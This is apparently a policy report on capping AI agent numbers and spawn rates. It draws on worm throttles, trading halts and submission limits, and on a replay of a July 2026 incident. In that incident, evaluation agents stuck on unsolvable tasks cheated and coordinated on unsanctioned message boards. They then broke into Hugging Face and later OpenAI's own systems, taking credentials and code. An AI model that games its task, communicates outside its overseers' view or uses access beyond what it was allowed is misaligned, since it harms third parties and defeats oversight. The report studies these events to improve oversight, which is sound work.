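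Microsoft built a related limit into Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004. Worms often try random addresses, and most of those attempts fail because no machine answers. The update therefore limited how many unfinished outgoing connection attempts a computer could have at once. Windows queued further attempts, processed them at a fixed rate, and logged an event. Microsoft's *Part 2*, a guide to the update's network protections, says that programs connecting to available machines at valid addresses would not reach the limit, but warns that some security tools, such as port scanners, might run more slowly.

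The limit was ten, and it annoyed users of file-sharing programs, which try many connections at once. By September 18, a website was directing readers to a program that removed the limit. SpeedGuide's *Windows XP SP2 tcpip.sys connection limit patch* (2004) argued that the limit would delay a worm by only a few seconds, because if each infected computer could infect ten others every second, the total would exceed the world's population within a minute.

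That calculation is wrong because it assumes that nearly every attempt finds a vulnerable machine. Suppose instead that one address in a thousand belongs to a vulnerable machine. At ten attempts a second, each infected computer finds a new victim every 100 seconds, and the worm needs about 19 minutes to grow from one machine to 75,000. At 400 attempts a second, the upper end of the HP team's estimate for Nimda, it needs 28 seconds. The limit might have slowed worms even more, because a failed attempt can take many seconds to end.

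SpeedGuide was still partly right. The limit makes the outbreak 40 times slower in this example, but 19 minutes is too short for most people to install a patch. Each newly infected computer also gets its own allowance of ten connections, so the outbreak still grows exponentially. A limit that applies separately to each AI agent also allows exponential growth.

It is unclear how much the limit slowed real worms. EventTracker's *Event Id 4226* quotes a statement that the Sasser worm would have taken much longer to spread if Windows had already had the limit, but gives no measurement. Later outbreaks can't show the limit's effect on its own, because the same update turned on the Windows firewall by default. Microsoft thought the firewall alone would have greatly reduced the impact of an earlier worm, Blaster.

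The next version of Windows, Vista, kept a limit but varied it by edition. According to TorrentFreak, it was 25 for the expensive Ultimate edition and 2 for Home Basic. Worms are no less dangerous on an expensive edition, so risk alone can't explain the difference. In 2009 Microsoft turned the limit off by default in Vista's second service pack, though administrators could turn it back on (Microsoft, *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista*, 2009). SpeedGuide reports that Microsoft turned the limit off for compatibility with applications.

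Limits in agent software could easily be loosened or removed too. Users notice every delay to their own work, but they don't see the outbreaks that the limits prevent, which would usually have affected someone else's computer. Anthropic has already loosened Claude Code's depth limit once after tightening it. Misbehavior is also harder to detect in an agent harness. Windows could use failed connections as a fairly specific sign of a worm, but a faulty orchestrator's requests for subagents can look entirely normal.

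### Trading halts

Stock traders, unlike computer worms, may react to the prospect of a limit. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987 to give people time to think before they sold.

A five-second trading pause seems to have helped on May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that the automatic pause in the main stock-index futures contract relieved some of the selling pressure and gave buyers time to return. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But the pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling, some to a penny. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

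Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual shares and funds, which caused new trouble. On August 24, 2015, there were nearly 1,300 such pauses, most of them in exchange-traded funds. Traders who would normally have brought the funds' prices back into line struggled to do so while so many were paused. Halting some agents in a group that depends on them could plausibly cause similar confusion.

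Regulators also revised the market-wide halt, which now stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so prices fell further after the halt on three of the four days but never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That may be right, but some of the group's members run the halts, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen otherwise.

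China's circuit breaker failed within four days. From January 4, 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On January 7, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the market opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening, and said that some investors had sold early to avoid being locked in, which pushed prices towards the threshold. Economists call this a magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows in a theoretical model how the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

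The thresholds probably made the rush to sell worse. Only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closed market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. But two bad days don't prove that the halts caused the rush, and investors were also worried about China's currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

A daily budget for starting agents might cause a milder rush. A developer who sees that the team has nearly used up its allowance has a reason to start agents now in case they are needed later, and an agent that can read its remaining allowance might do the same. A steady rate limit gives less reason to hurry, because anyone who misses a permit waits minutes rather than the rest of the day.

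Trading halts also rely on the thousands of people with money at stake who are already watching and can use even a few minutes. A company that pauses its agents at three in the morning may have nobody watching, in which case a 15-minute pause that ends automatically would achieve nothing.

### Limits on how much each person can submit

Organizations that review research papers have recently begun to limit how many each person can submit, because AI makes papers much quicker to write. Naito reports that in 2026 the research repository arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author up to five papers for its 2027 edition and requires a video of an author explaining each one (STOC program committee, *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). The conference's two previous editions each drew about 800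 submissions, but its public list showed 1,665 in November 2026.

Those numbers are compatible, because a limit per person doesn't bound the total. If $P$ people may each submit $k$ papers, the most they can submit is

$$k \times P$$

and this rises whenever more people take part. With a limit of five, 333 authors working alone could have submitted all 1,665 papers. If 1,665 authors had submitted one paper each, none of them would have come near the limit.

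Modest increases by many people can also stay within such a limit. Naito cites a study in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, depending on their field and background. An author who used to submit two papers to a conference would still submit fewer than four after an 89% increase. A limit of five restrains only the most prolific authors. It may have kept STOC's total lower than it would have been, but the total still doubled.

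A limit's effect also depends on how papers are counted. STOC counts each paper against every author, so three researchers who always write together can submit at most five. If arXiv counts only the person who submits, the same three can take turns and post six papers a month. Naito lists limits per submitter among the measures that slow the growth of reviewers' workload, but they do so only if the number of submitters stops growing.

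The same arithmetic applies to agents. If the example company lets each of its 24 developers start five agents a day, the total stays within the 120 runs its reviewers can check. If it hires another 24 developers, the total doubles to 240 without anyone breaking a rule. A limit per person still stops one developer from using up everyone's share, but the company also needs a limit on the whole deployment.

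A company decides who can start agents on its systems, but a conference can't control how many people write papers. A model provider with a growing number of customers is closer to arXiv's position.

### When slowing a process helped

The worm throttle succeeded in its tests largely because Nimda made more than a hundred times as many new connections a second as a normal computer, so the HP team could set a limit that stopped the worm without disrupting people's work. For many developers, agent numbers may show a similar gap between normal and faulty behavior. Jellyfish Research found that most Claude Code users ran only one or two sessions at a time, so a sudden request for 100 agents would stand out among them, though not at a laboratory that regularly runs thousands. Before setting a limit, a company could compare the highest start rate in its normal logs with the rate of a deliberately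 faulty orchestrator in a sandbox. If the faulty rate falls within the normal range, a rate limit will either delay good work or let the fault through.

Trading halts don't need such a gap, because they stop everyone. That makes them simpler, but each halt also interrupts every honest trade. For agents, the equivalent is pausing the whole deployment, which a company could reasonably reserve for emergencies.

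Wide coverage mattered in every field. On the test network, four unthrottled machines out of 16 were enough to keep Nimda spreading, and the 2010 pause in futures trading left individual shares unprotected. Partial adoption of the throttle still cut traffic, so Tom Ptacek of the security company Arbor Networks went too far when he told IT World Canada that a defense against worms can't be "piecemeal or incremental". Full coverage is realistic inside one company if its limit includes scheduled agents, resumed agents and every developer's sessions. Across the whole internet, it is about as unlikely for agents as it was for worms.

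Someone also has to use the time that a limit gives. In the Associated Press's *HP Works On Software To Slow Computer Worms* (2004), Redmond said that the throttle only contains a virus and that a network administrator still has to remove it. More time doesn't guarantee that anybody will act. When Slammer appeared, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months, but many organizations hadn't installed it, partly because patching was costly and difficult. If the example company's alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, cutting starts from 15 an hour to five would only slow the fault down.

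## Testing a limit against the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Before a company depends on its alerts, it can test whether anybody acts on them. It can run a shutdown drill, plant faults, try a few agents before launching many, and replay a past incident to see what a limit would have changed. The best-documented incident to replay is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Drills, planted faults, trials and replays

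The example company's exposure of 70 instances is based on the assumption that it can stop a fault within four hours. A shutdown drill can test this if its harmless tree of agents includes awkward cases, such as an idle scheduled agent and one that runs through a second provider. An engineer who didn't build the tree should stop the agents, and the clock should run until the providers' meters show no more activity. If the whole cycle takes six hours, the exposure is 100 instances, and the company has to lower its rate or speed up its shutdown.

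Such a drill also tests whether the company knows what is running. By July 23, OpenAI had reportedly shut down every workload that used the family of research models involved in the July incident. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on July 29.

A planted fault can test the counter itself. The company writes an orchestrator that requests subagents without end, through each possible route in turn, and checks the recorded start times. For any two starts, numbered $i$ and $j$ in order of time, a token bucket with burst $B$ and rate $r$ should guarantee that

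$$j - i + 1 \le B + r\,(t_j - t_i)$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the times of the two starts. With a burst of 10 and 15 starts an hour, the eleventh agent can't start until four minutes after the first. If it does, some route bypasses the counter, or several requests passed the check at the same moment. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this general kind, which regularly test whether its security controls work.

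A trial with a few agents is good at finding faults that any agent would show by itself, but worse at finding faults that arise between agents. The failures of multi-agent systems that Reid and colleagues list include collective abilities that no single agent has. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so a trial with 1% of the agents includes only about 0.01% of the possible pairs. A trial also has to last long enough. In July, the first agents did not message each other until about 19 hours after they started, so a trial that ended after half a day would have missed that first message.

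To replay a past incident, the company runs the incident's agent start times through its proposed limit and counts the starts that the limit would have refused or delayed. It should do the same with the logs of an ordinary month to see how much legitimate work the limit would block or delay. Neither replay shows how people and agents would have reacted to the limit. Staff might have raised it, and the agents might have found another way to reach their goals.

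OpenAI used a replay to judge its monitors and concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch an unfamiliar one. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and earlier alerts had not led anyone to stop the tests for long.

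### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' agents have. It intended each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

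OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Wijk and colleagues date the start to July 8, although the first transcripts they examined begin at around 21:00 on July 7 (all times here are in UTC). The main unsanctioned message board appeared late on July 8, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. More agents joined after OpenAI launched further sets on July 10 and 11. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

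| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for each other during training | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared internal service | Staff paused evaluations, rebuilt the service and resumed |
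| July 8 | Set up new message boards | OpenAI describes no response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Staff received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI blocked new launches and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The evidence is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. The outside investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and looked almost entirely at the last week of that period. For the earlier warnings and the events of July 19, the only source is OpenAI's account, which the investigators did not check. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, and it withheld some figures. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

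The investigators estimate that the transcripts they examined cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts are missing small parts, and about 7% contain tool results that agents had faked in small experiments. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. These flaws probably don't change the overall picture much. A more serious problem for judging limits is that they studied only agents that had used the board, so their data can't show why most of the agents never joined it.

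### Eleven days to stop the agents

If the fault began with the first message after the service was rebuilt, at 16:01 on July 8, OpenAI took just over 11 days to begin stopping the agents. The example company's rate limit would allow about 4,000 starts in that time. Even after the alert on July 19, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

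Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June 27 alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. The delay came mostly from the time people took to understand the problem and decide what to do about it. A limit on agent numbers gives people more time for both, but 22 days passed between the June alert and the July 19 shutdown, and a few more days seem unlikely to have helped.

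OpenAI has since changed how it makes these decisions. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would probably have had to stop the evaluation, because the activity they had found was real. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt all evaluations of a given type across the company, and working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

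OpenAI is also strengthening the isolation of its research systems and plans to clarify who may order a shutdown. Its plan doesn't limit how many agents staff may launch. Shortening the cycle could well achieve more than such a limit. If people could stop everything within an hour of a fault, the example company's exposure would be 25 instead of 4,000. But OpenAI's 30-minute periods are targets, and the first begins only when a monitor flags something. A drill would show whether staff can meet them.

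### What limits on numbers would have done

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators tested what a limit on agent numbers would have changed, so the rest of this analysis is inference from their timelines.

A limit on subagents would have done very little. People launched these agents, and the group on the message board grew because agents already running found it and joined. A depth limit of zero, which stops agents from starting others, would still have allowed all 1,200 to meet.

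A spawn rate limit would have had to cover launches by staff. At 15 starts an hour, launching 20,000 agents (an assumed figure, since the investigators give only "tens of thousands") would have taken nearly eight weeks. Only about 1,200 would have started by the time agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, early on July 11. If 6% of those had joined the board (the share that 1,200 is of 20,000), it would have had about 70 members. The limit would almost certainly have reduced the scale of the attack, but OpenAI would hardly have accepted a two-month evaluation. A limit of about 210 starts an hour would have let the evaluation finish in four days. It would have slowed the first day's arrivals but not given people much time to react.

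The best evidence on how the number of agents running at once affected the attack comes from about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. The investigators could not determine why. Activity then fell, and the attack wound down, which suggests that a low cap on the number running at once could have weakened it. But the agents that stopped included all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for. The drop in numbers may therefore explain only part of the decline.

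The agents that kept running also did serious damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, they took more of Hugging Face's credentials on the afternoon of July 12 and downloaded its source code early on July 13. Reducing the number of agents that late, without also cutting off their access, would not have protected Hugging Face.

Counting the agents' messages to each other might have worked better. These messages took up about 1.2 million entries in a shared service that the agents were supposed to use only for obtaining software. The normal number of such messages was zero, so an alarm could have had a very low threshold without disturbing legitimate work. The worm throttle benefited from a similar gap between normal and faulty behavior. However, choosing the right thing to count is much easier after an incident, and the agents also communicated in other places.

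### Making the next set wait

A staged launch divides a large run into sets and starts each one only after people have reviewed the one before. Such a rule could have kept out the agents launched on July 10 and 11. That would have mattered because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and those that found the board at its height joined very quickly. But the first set would have kept running unless the reviewers had also stopped it.

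The rule would have helped only if the review had found the board. Suppose the first set contained 20,000 agents. Six hours after the main board appeared, 76 agents had posted on it, or about one in 260. A reviewer who read 60 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 20% chance of including one of theirs. Reviewers could have improved the odds by choosing transcripts from the tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of all tasks, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of those discussed on the board. If the agents on the board were distributed in the same way, 60 transcripts from the unsolved tasks would have had about a 62% chance of including at least one of theirs. The reviewers would have needed AI agents, with rate limits to match, to read such long transcripts in time.

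OpenAI had in effect tried a pause for review. After the outage on July 4, it paused several evaluations while staff investigated, closed the security holes they found, and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents had a new message board by the next day. The pause failed because staff treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software and didn't ask why agents kept contacting each other. A staged launch therefore needs a list of questions that reviewers must answer before the next set of agents starts. One could be whether any agent has communicated outside its approved channels. If one had, the next set would wait until reviewers could explain why.

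The size of each set also matters. If the first set has 100 agents and each later set is twice as large, eight sets launch more than 20,000 agents. If each set runs for a day and people review it for another, the whole launch takes 16 days. Growing tenfold each time, from 20 to 20,000, takes only four sets and eight days, but about 90% of the agents are then in the last set, and people can't review the risk those agents add until after they have run. Doubling seems the better choice for a new model or an evaluation with safeguards switched off. The extra eight days would be harder to justify for a model and task that people know well.

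### Starting with fewer agents

A smaller first launch would probably have slowed the agents' collective work. Fewer agents would have noticed each other, and the board would have had fewer members to share discoveries and divide up tasks. But a smaller launch might not have prevented the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and in July they set up another board about five hours before the main one, so the boards were not a one-off result of a single huge launch.

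The attack also began with discoveries by very few agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and, 19 hours later, the first way to extract data from its servers. If each agent has an independent probability $p$ of making such a discovery, the chance that at least one of $n$ agents makes it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 700, an invented figure, the chance that at least one agent finds the weakness is 63% with 700 agents and 10% with 70. Cutting the number of agents by a factor of ten is worthwhile in this calculation. But a more capable model would raise $p$, and once an agent posts its discovery on a shared board, every other agent can use it. Launching small groups one after another would also add up to the same total number of attempts, unless people stopped the launches or fixed the weakness in between.

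Changing how the agents ran may help more than limiting their number. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with the harness and instructions used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. This estimate is crude because agents on a shared board influence each other, but the reduction compares well with what any practical limit on numbers could have achieved.

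### The attack on July 19

Even seven attackers could be too many if they can build on others' work. On July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports that some of them, running on a different research model, found keys and code that agents had left on the shared service during the earlier attack. They used these to regain administrator access to the service. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents did this, but reusing finished work probably takes far fewer agents than producing it. A group small enough to start within the example company's burst of 10, or to be legal under Davenport's proposed ban on large swarms, might have been able to regain that access.

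Limits on the earlier launches might have made the July 19 attack harder, because fewer agents would probably have left less for later ones to find. A small group of agents can build on work that a large group left on shared systems, days after most of the large group has stopped. A company that launches agents in sets should therefore clear shared storage and replace any exposed credentials before each new set. It also needs to restrict what a single agent can reach, because a few agents can do serious damage before any count looks unusual.

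## Whether the law should require limits

As of early December 2026, no known law or bill caps how many AI agents a person or company may run, or how fast agents may start other agents. A smaller jurisdiction could have a rule that this report missed, but the prominent American and European measures regulate other things, such as safety plans, shutdown and how capable a model may be.

### What the law already requires

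The closest existing rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with a "stop" button or a similar way to bring the system to a safe halt. The article sets no deadline for stopping a fault and no maximum number of agents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

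Many agents will fall outside those duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An ordinary coding agent with a hundred subagents probably meets neither condition. The boundaries are also unclear. In a study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, researchers could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

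Even for high-risk systems, the Act puts most of the burden on the provider. The organization that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and suspend it when serious risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the organization doesn't clearly have to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. On that reading, a provider could supply a harness with a sensible spawn limit, and the organization using it could legally switch the limit off.

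American state laws focus on the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

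The example company uses models but does not develop them, so these three laws would not require it to publish or report anything. A developer's incident report mostly helps prevent the next incident. Even the company's modest limit allows 1,090 agent starts in 72 hours.

### What lawmakers and company leaders propose

Two bills in Congress deal with stopping agents. The first, the Stop Rogue AI Act by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, calls for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) links the bill to the attack on Hugging Face. NIST would write the standards, and Common Dreams reports that they would be voluntary.

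The second bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, is stricter. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would also require developers to maintain the technical capacity to shut models down, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). That capacity is necessary but would not have been enough in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation but decided to let it continue. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

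The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules. It would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to bypass restrictions to hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It is unclear whether self-replication is also on the list. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions neither replication nor the number of agents.

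If the list did include self-replication, the bill would ban models that can copy themselves, no matter how few were running. It would not necessarily restrict an orchestrator that starts subagents through its harness, since the model stays on the provider's servers. Two other bills call for studying replication. One would fund a NIST program to develop ways to detect and prevent it, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman. The other, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require a report on any self-replication that tests reveal, according to the text on congress.wiki.

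The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances. *Reason* points out that the sponsors themselves say current models already have some of the forbidden traits. A bill in Britain would also ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

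Others want to limit the pace of development. Casar has suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator are introducing a bill with "speed limits" to slow AI's advance, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’* that Senator Cantwell has warned specifically of autonomous "swarms", but wants federal guardrails and independent testing.

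The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on November 30. They proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

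A limit on capability would apply to each model, however many copies were running. Limits on capability and limits on the number of copies can partly substitute for each other. If using a less capable model halved each agent's small chance of finding a way into a server, launching twice as many agents would restore nearly all the original risk. A capability limit therefore doesn't remove the reason to monitor how many agents are running.

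### The case for outlawing swarms

Davenport makes the most direct case for a legal limit on the number of agents. He argues that agents need a person in the loop to behave well, which is possible only with a small group of agents. Beyond perhaps ten, "no human or group of them could keep track". The potential for harm also seems to grow with the number of agents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Davenport cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on the code-sharing site RubyGems and on Australian government websites, and notes that hackers already use swarms of agents to investigate targets.

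Davenport also draws on a Google DeepMind paper that applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to groups of agents. According to the paper, shared governance depends above all on how easy monitoring is. The DeepMind researchers hope that agents will monitor each other, but they admit that nobody has worked out how. Davenport concludes that people will have to do the monitoring, which requires keeping the groups small.

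The worry about AI monitors is reasonable, since operators rarely know what their monitors miss. The number ten is much harder to defend. Nine agents with 20-minute runs complete 216 runs in an eight-hour day, nearly twice what the example company's two reviewers can check. A firm with a hundred such reviewers could check 6,000 runs a day. A group can keep track of more agents than one person can by dividing them up, although reviewers who each see a few agents may miss a fault that arises between agents.

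The law would also have to define "swarm". If a swarm means agents set up to cooperate, the launch in the July incident would have been legal, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. If it means any large number of agents under one operator, the ban would also cover a company whose chatbot answers a thousand customers at once.

### Limiting the agency of each agent

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose enforceable ceilings on agency, which they compare to emission standards. They divide agency into three measurable parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it works without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

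Their method works inside the model, which represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers would train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a trait such as persistence from those numbers. To reduce the trait, the software would shift the numbers as the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at one layer, $v$ is the direction associated with the trait, and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. A second probe would measure the result, and a controller would adjust $\alpha$ until the reading matched a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could then set a maximum reading, and a lower maximum for sensitive uses.

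Nobody has shown that this works for agency, and Boddy and Joseph present it as a hypothesis that needs testing across different agents and uses. A ceiling on each agent would also leave the number of agents unrestricted. If an orchestrator replaced every subagent that gave up, the whole tree could be far more persistent than any agent in it. The idea is still a useful complement to counting agents, because ten highly persistent agents may well be more dangerous than a hundred that stop and ask for guidance.

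### Doubts about monitoring

Some legal scholars doubt that people can monitor agents well enough for any rule to depend on it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that monitoring will be costly if agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that human oversight alone isn't enough. AI monitors could help, but they have the same weaknesses as other agents, and trusting them too much could lead to widespread failures. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so someone still has to prevent them, and fines or prison don't deter an agent that doesn't value money or freedom.

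Gardhouse and colleagues raise similar doubts about emergency controls. An automatic kill switch needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. Both may be missing when agents take irreversible actions in unfamiliar situations.

These scholars don't propose a cap on agent numbers, but their doubts strengthen the case for one. A spawn rate limit reduces the number of faulty agents even when nobody has foreseen or noticed the fault. The same doubts weaken the case for a law that orders companies to catch faults quickly, unless it makes companies that can't do so run fewer agents.

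### A fixed number or a tested stopping time

A law could set a numerical cap, such as ten agents running at once. It could instead require an operator to show that it can detect and stop a fault within a stated time, however many agents it runs. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes would have exceeded that cap but could have met the second requirement.

A time limit alone would let exposure grow with the size of the deployment. If every operator had to stop faults within an hour, exposure would be 25 instances for the example company and 3,600 for a laboratory that started one agent a second. The duty could instead cap exposure, so that an operator's permitted start rate depends on how fast it can stop a fault. With a cap of 50 instances and a burst of 10, the example company could start ten agents an hour with its four-hour cycle, or 80 if it cut the cycle to half an hour. Regulators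 could set a lower cap for agents that can move money or attack computers.

A cap is less clear than it seems because the law would have to define an agent, and even Anthropic's own products count agents differently. With a performance duty, it is hard to decide when the clock should start. OpenAI's new 30-minute target begins when a monitor flags something, so a law that copied it would reward companies with slow monitors. Starting the clock when the fault begins is better, but people can measure that reliably only for planted faults or after an investigation.

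Caps are easier to check than a performance duty, which requires tests. An inspector can roughly check a cap on any day by comparing the harness's log with the provider's meter. In a test, an operator that stops all 60 planted faults in time could still fail on up to about 5% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level, and the tests reveal little about other kinds of fault. An independent tester should choose the faults, because the operator would be tempted to plant easy ones.

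A fixed limit on the number of agents would probably become outdated. Ten agents will do more work each year as models improve, and a cap that seems cautious now could soon be too loose for safety or too strict for ordinary business. Rules can date quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before today's agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its assumption of stable, clearly bounded systems fits them poorly. A performance duty should last longer, because the time people need to understand a problem changes slowly. Regulators would still have to revise the permitted exposure as each agent became able to do more harm in an hour.

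A cap would cost small firms much less than round-the-clock staffing or testing, since complying might take one change to a setting. Keeping someone on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time employees can cover. Sixty one-hour tests would take all the time the example company's two reviewers have in a week. The company could avoid night shifts by pausing its agents overnight, but it would still have to pay for the tests.

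The best rule may combine the two. Every operator would start with a low default cap, and those that wanted more agents would have to pass a test of how fast they can stop a fault. Few would need the test if most users run only one or two sessions at a time, as Jellyfish Research found. The law would have to count affiliated companies together, or a large firm could get around the cap by dividing itself into many small ones. It would also be sensible to require measurement and reporting for a year or two before setting the default, because any number chosen today would be largely a guess.

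### Counting, reporting and borders

The operator is in the best position to count its agents, and an auditor could compare its figures with the model provider's usage records. Providers shouldn't be the only ones counting, since they earn more money when agents use their models more.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A regulator could use a registry to see which products exist and who is responsible for them. It would be a poor way to count instances, because the example company starts 120 a day and most would have finished before anyone looked at the entry.

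Larger operators could report each year the highest number of agents running at once, the fastest start rate, the oversight cycle time measured in drills, and the share of planted faults that reviewers found. After a serious incident, they would also report when the fault began, when each stage of the response ended, and how many agents started in between. They would not have to disclose what the agents were working on. Operators should have to report an incident even if its cause has not been proven. The AI Act requires an established causal link between the system and the incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this link hard to show when a model, its tools and other companies' systems all contributed.

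The AI Act offers a usable model for services that cross borders. It covers any provider that puts systems on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any system whose output people use in the EU. Caps are awkward across borders because one agent may serve customers in several countries, and each regulator would have to decide which agents to count. Under a performance duty, an operator could show every regulator the same test results, and small firms would save money if regulators accepted each other's tests.

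Enforcing either rule against a foreign company would be difficult. The AI Act lets authorities, in some circumstances, ask third parties to restrict access to the interfaces customers use to reach a system. That could cut off a foreign company's hosted service, but it wouldn't stop someone from running agents on private hardware.

### What courts and regulators may decide first

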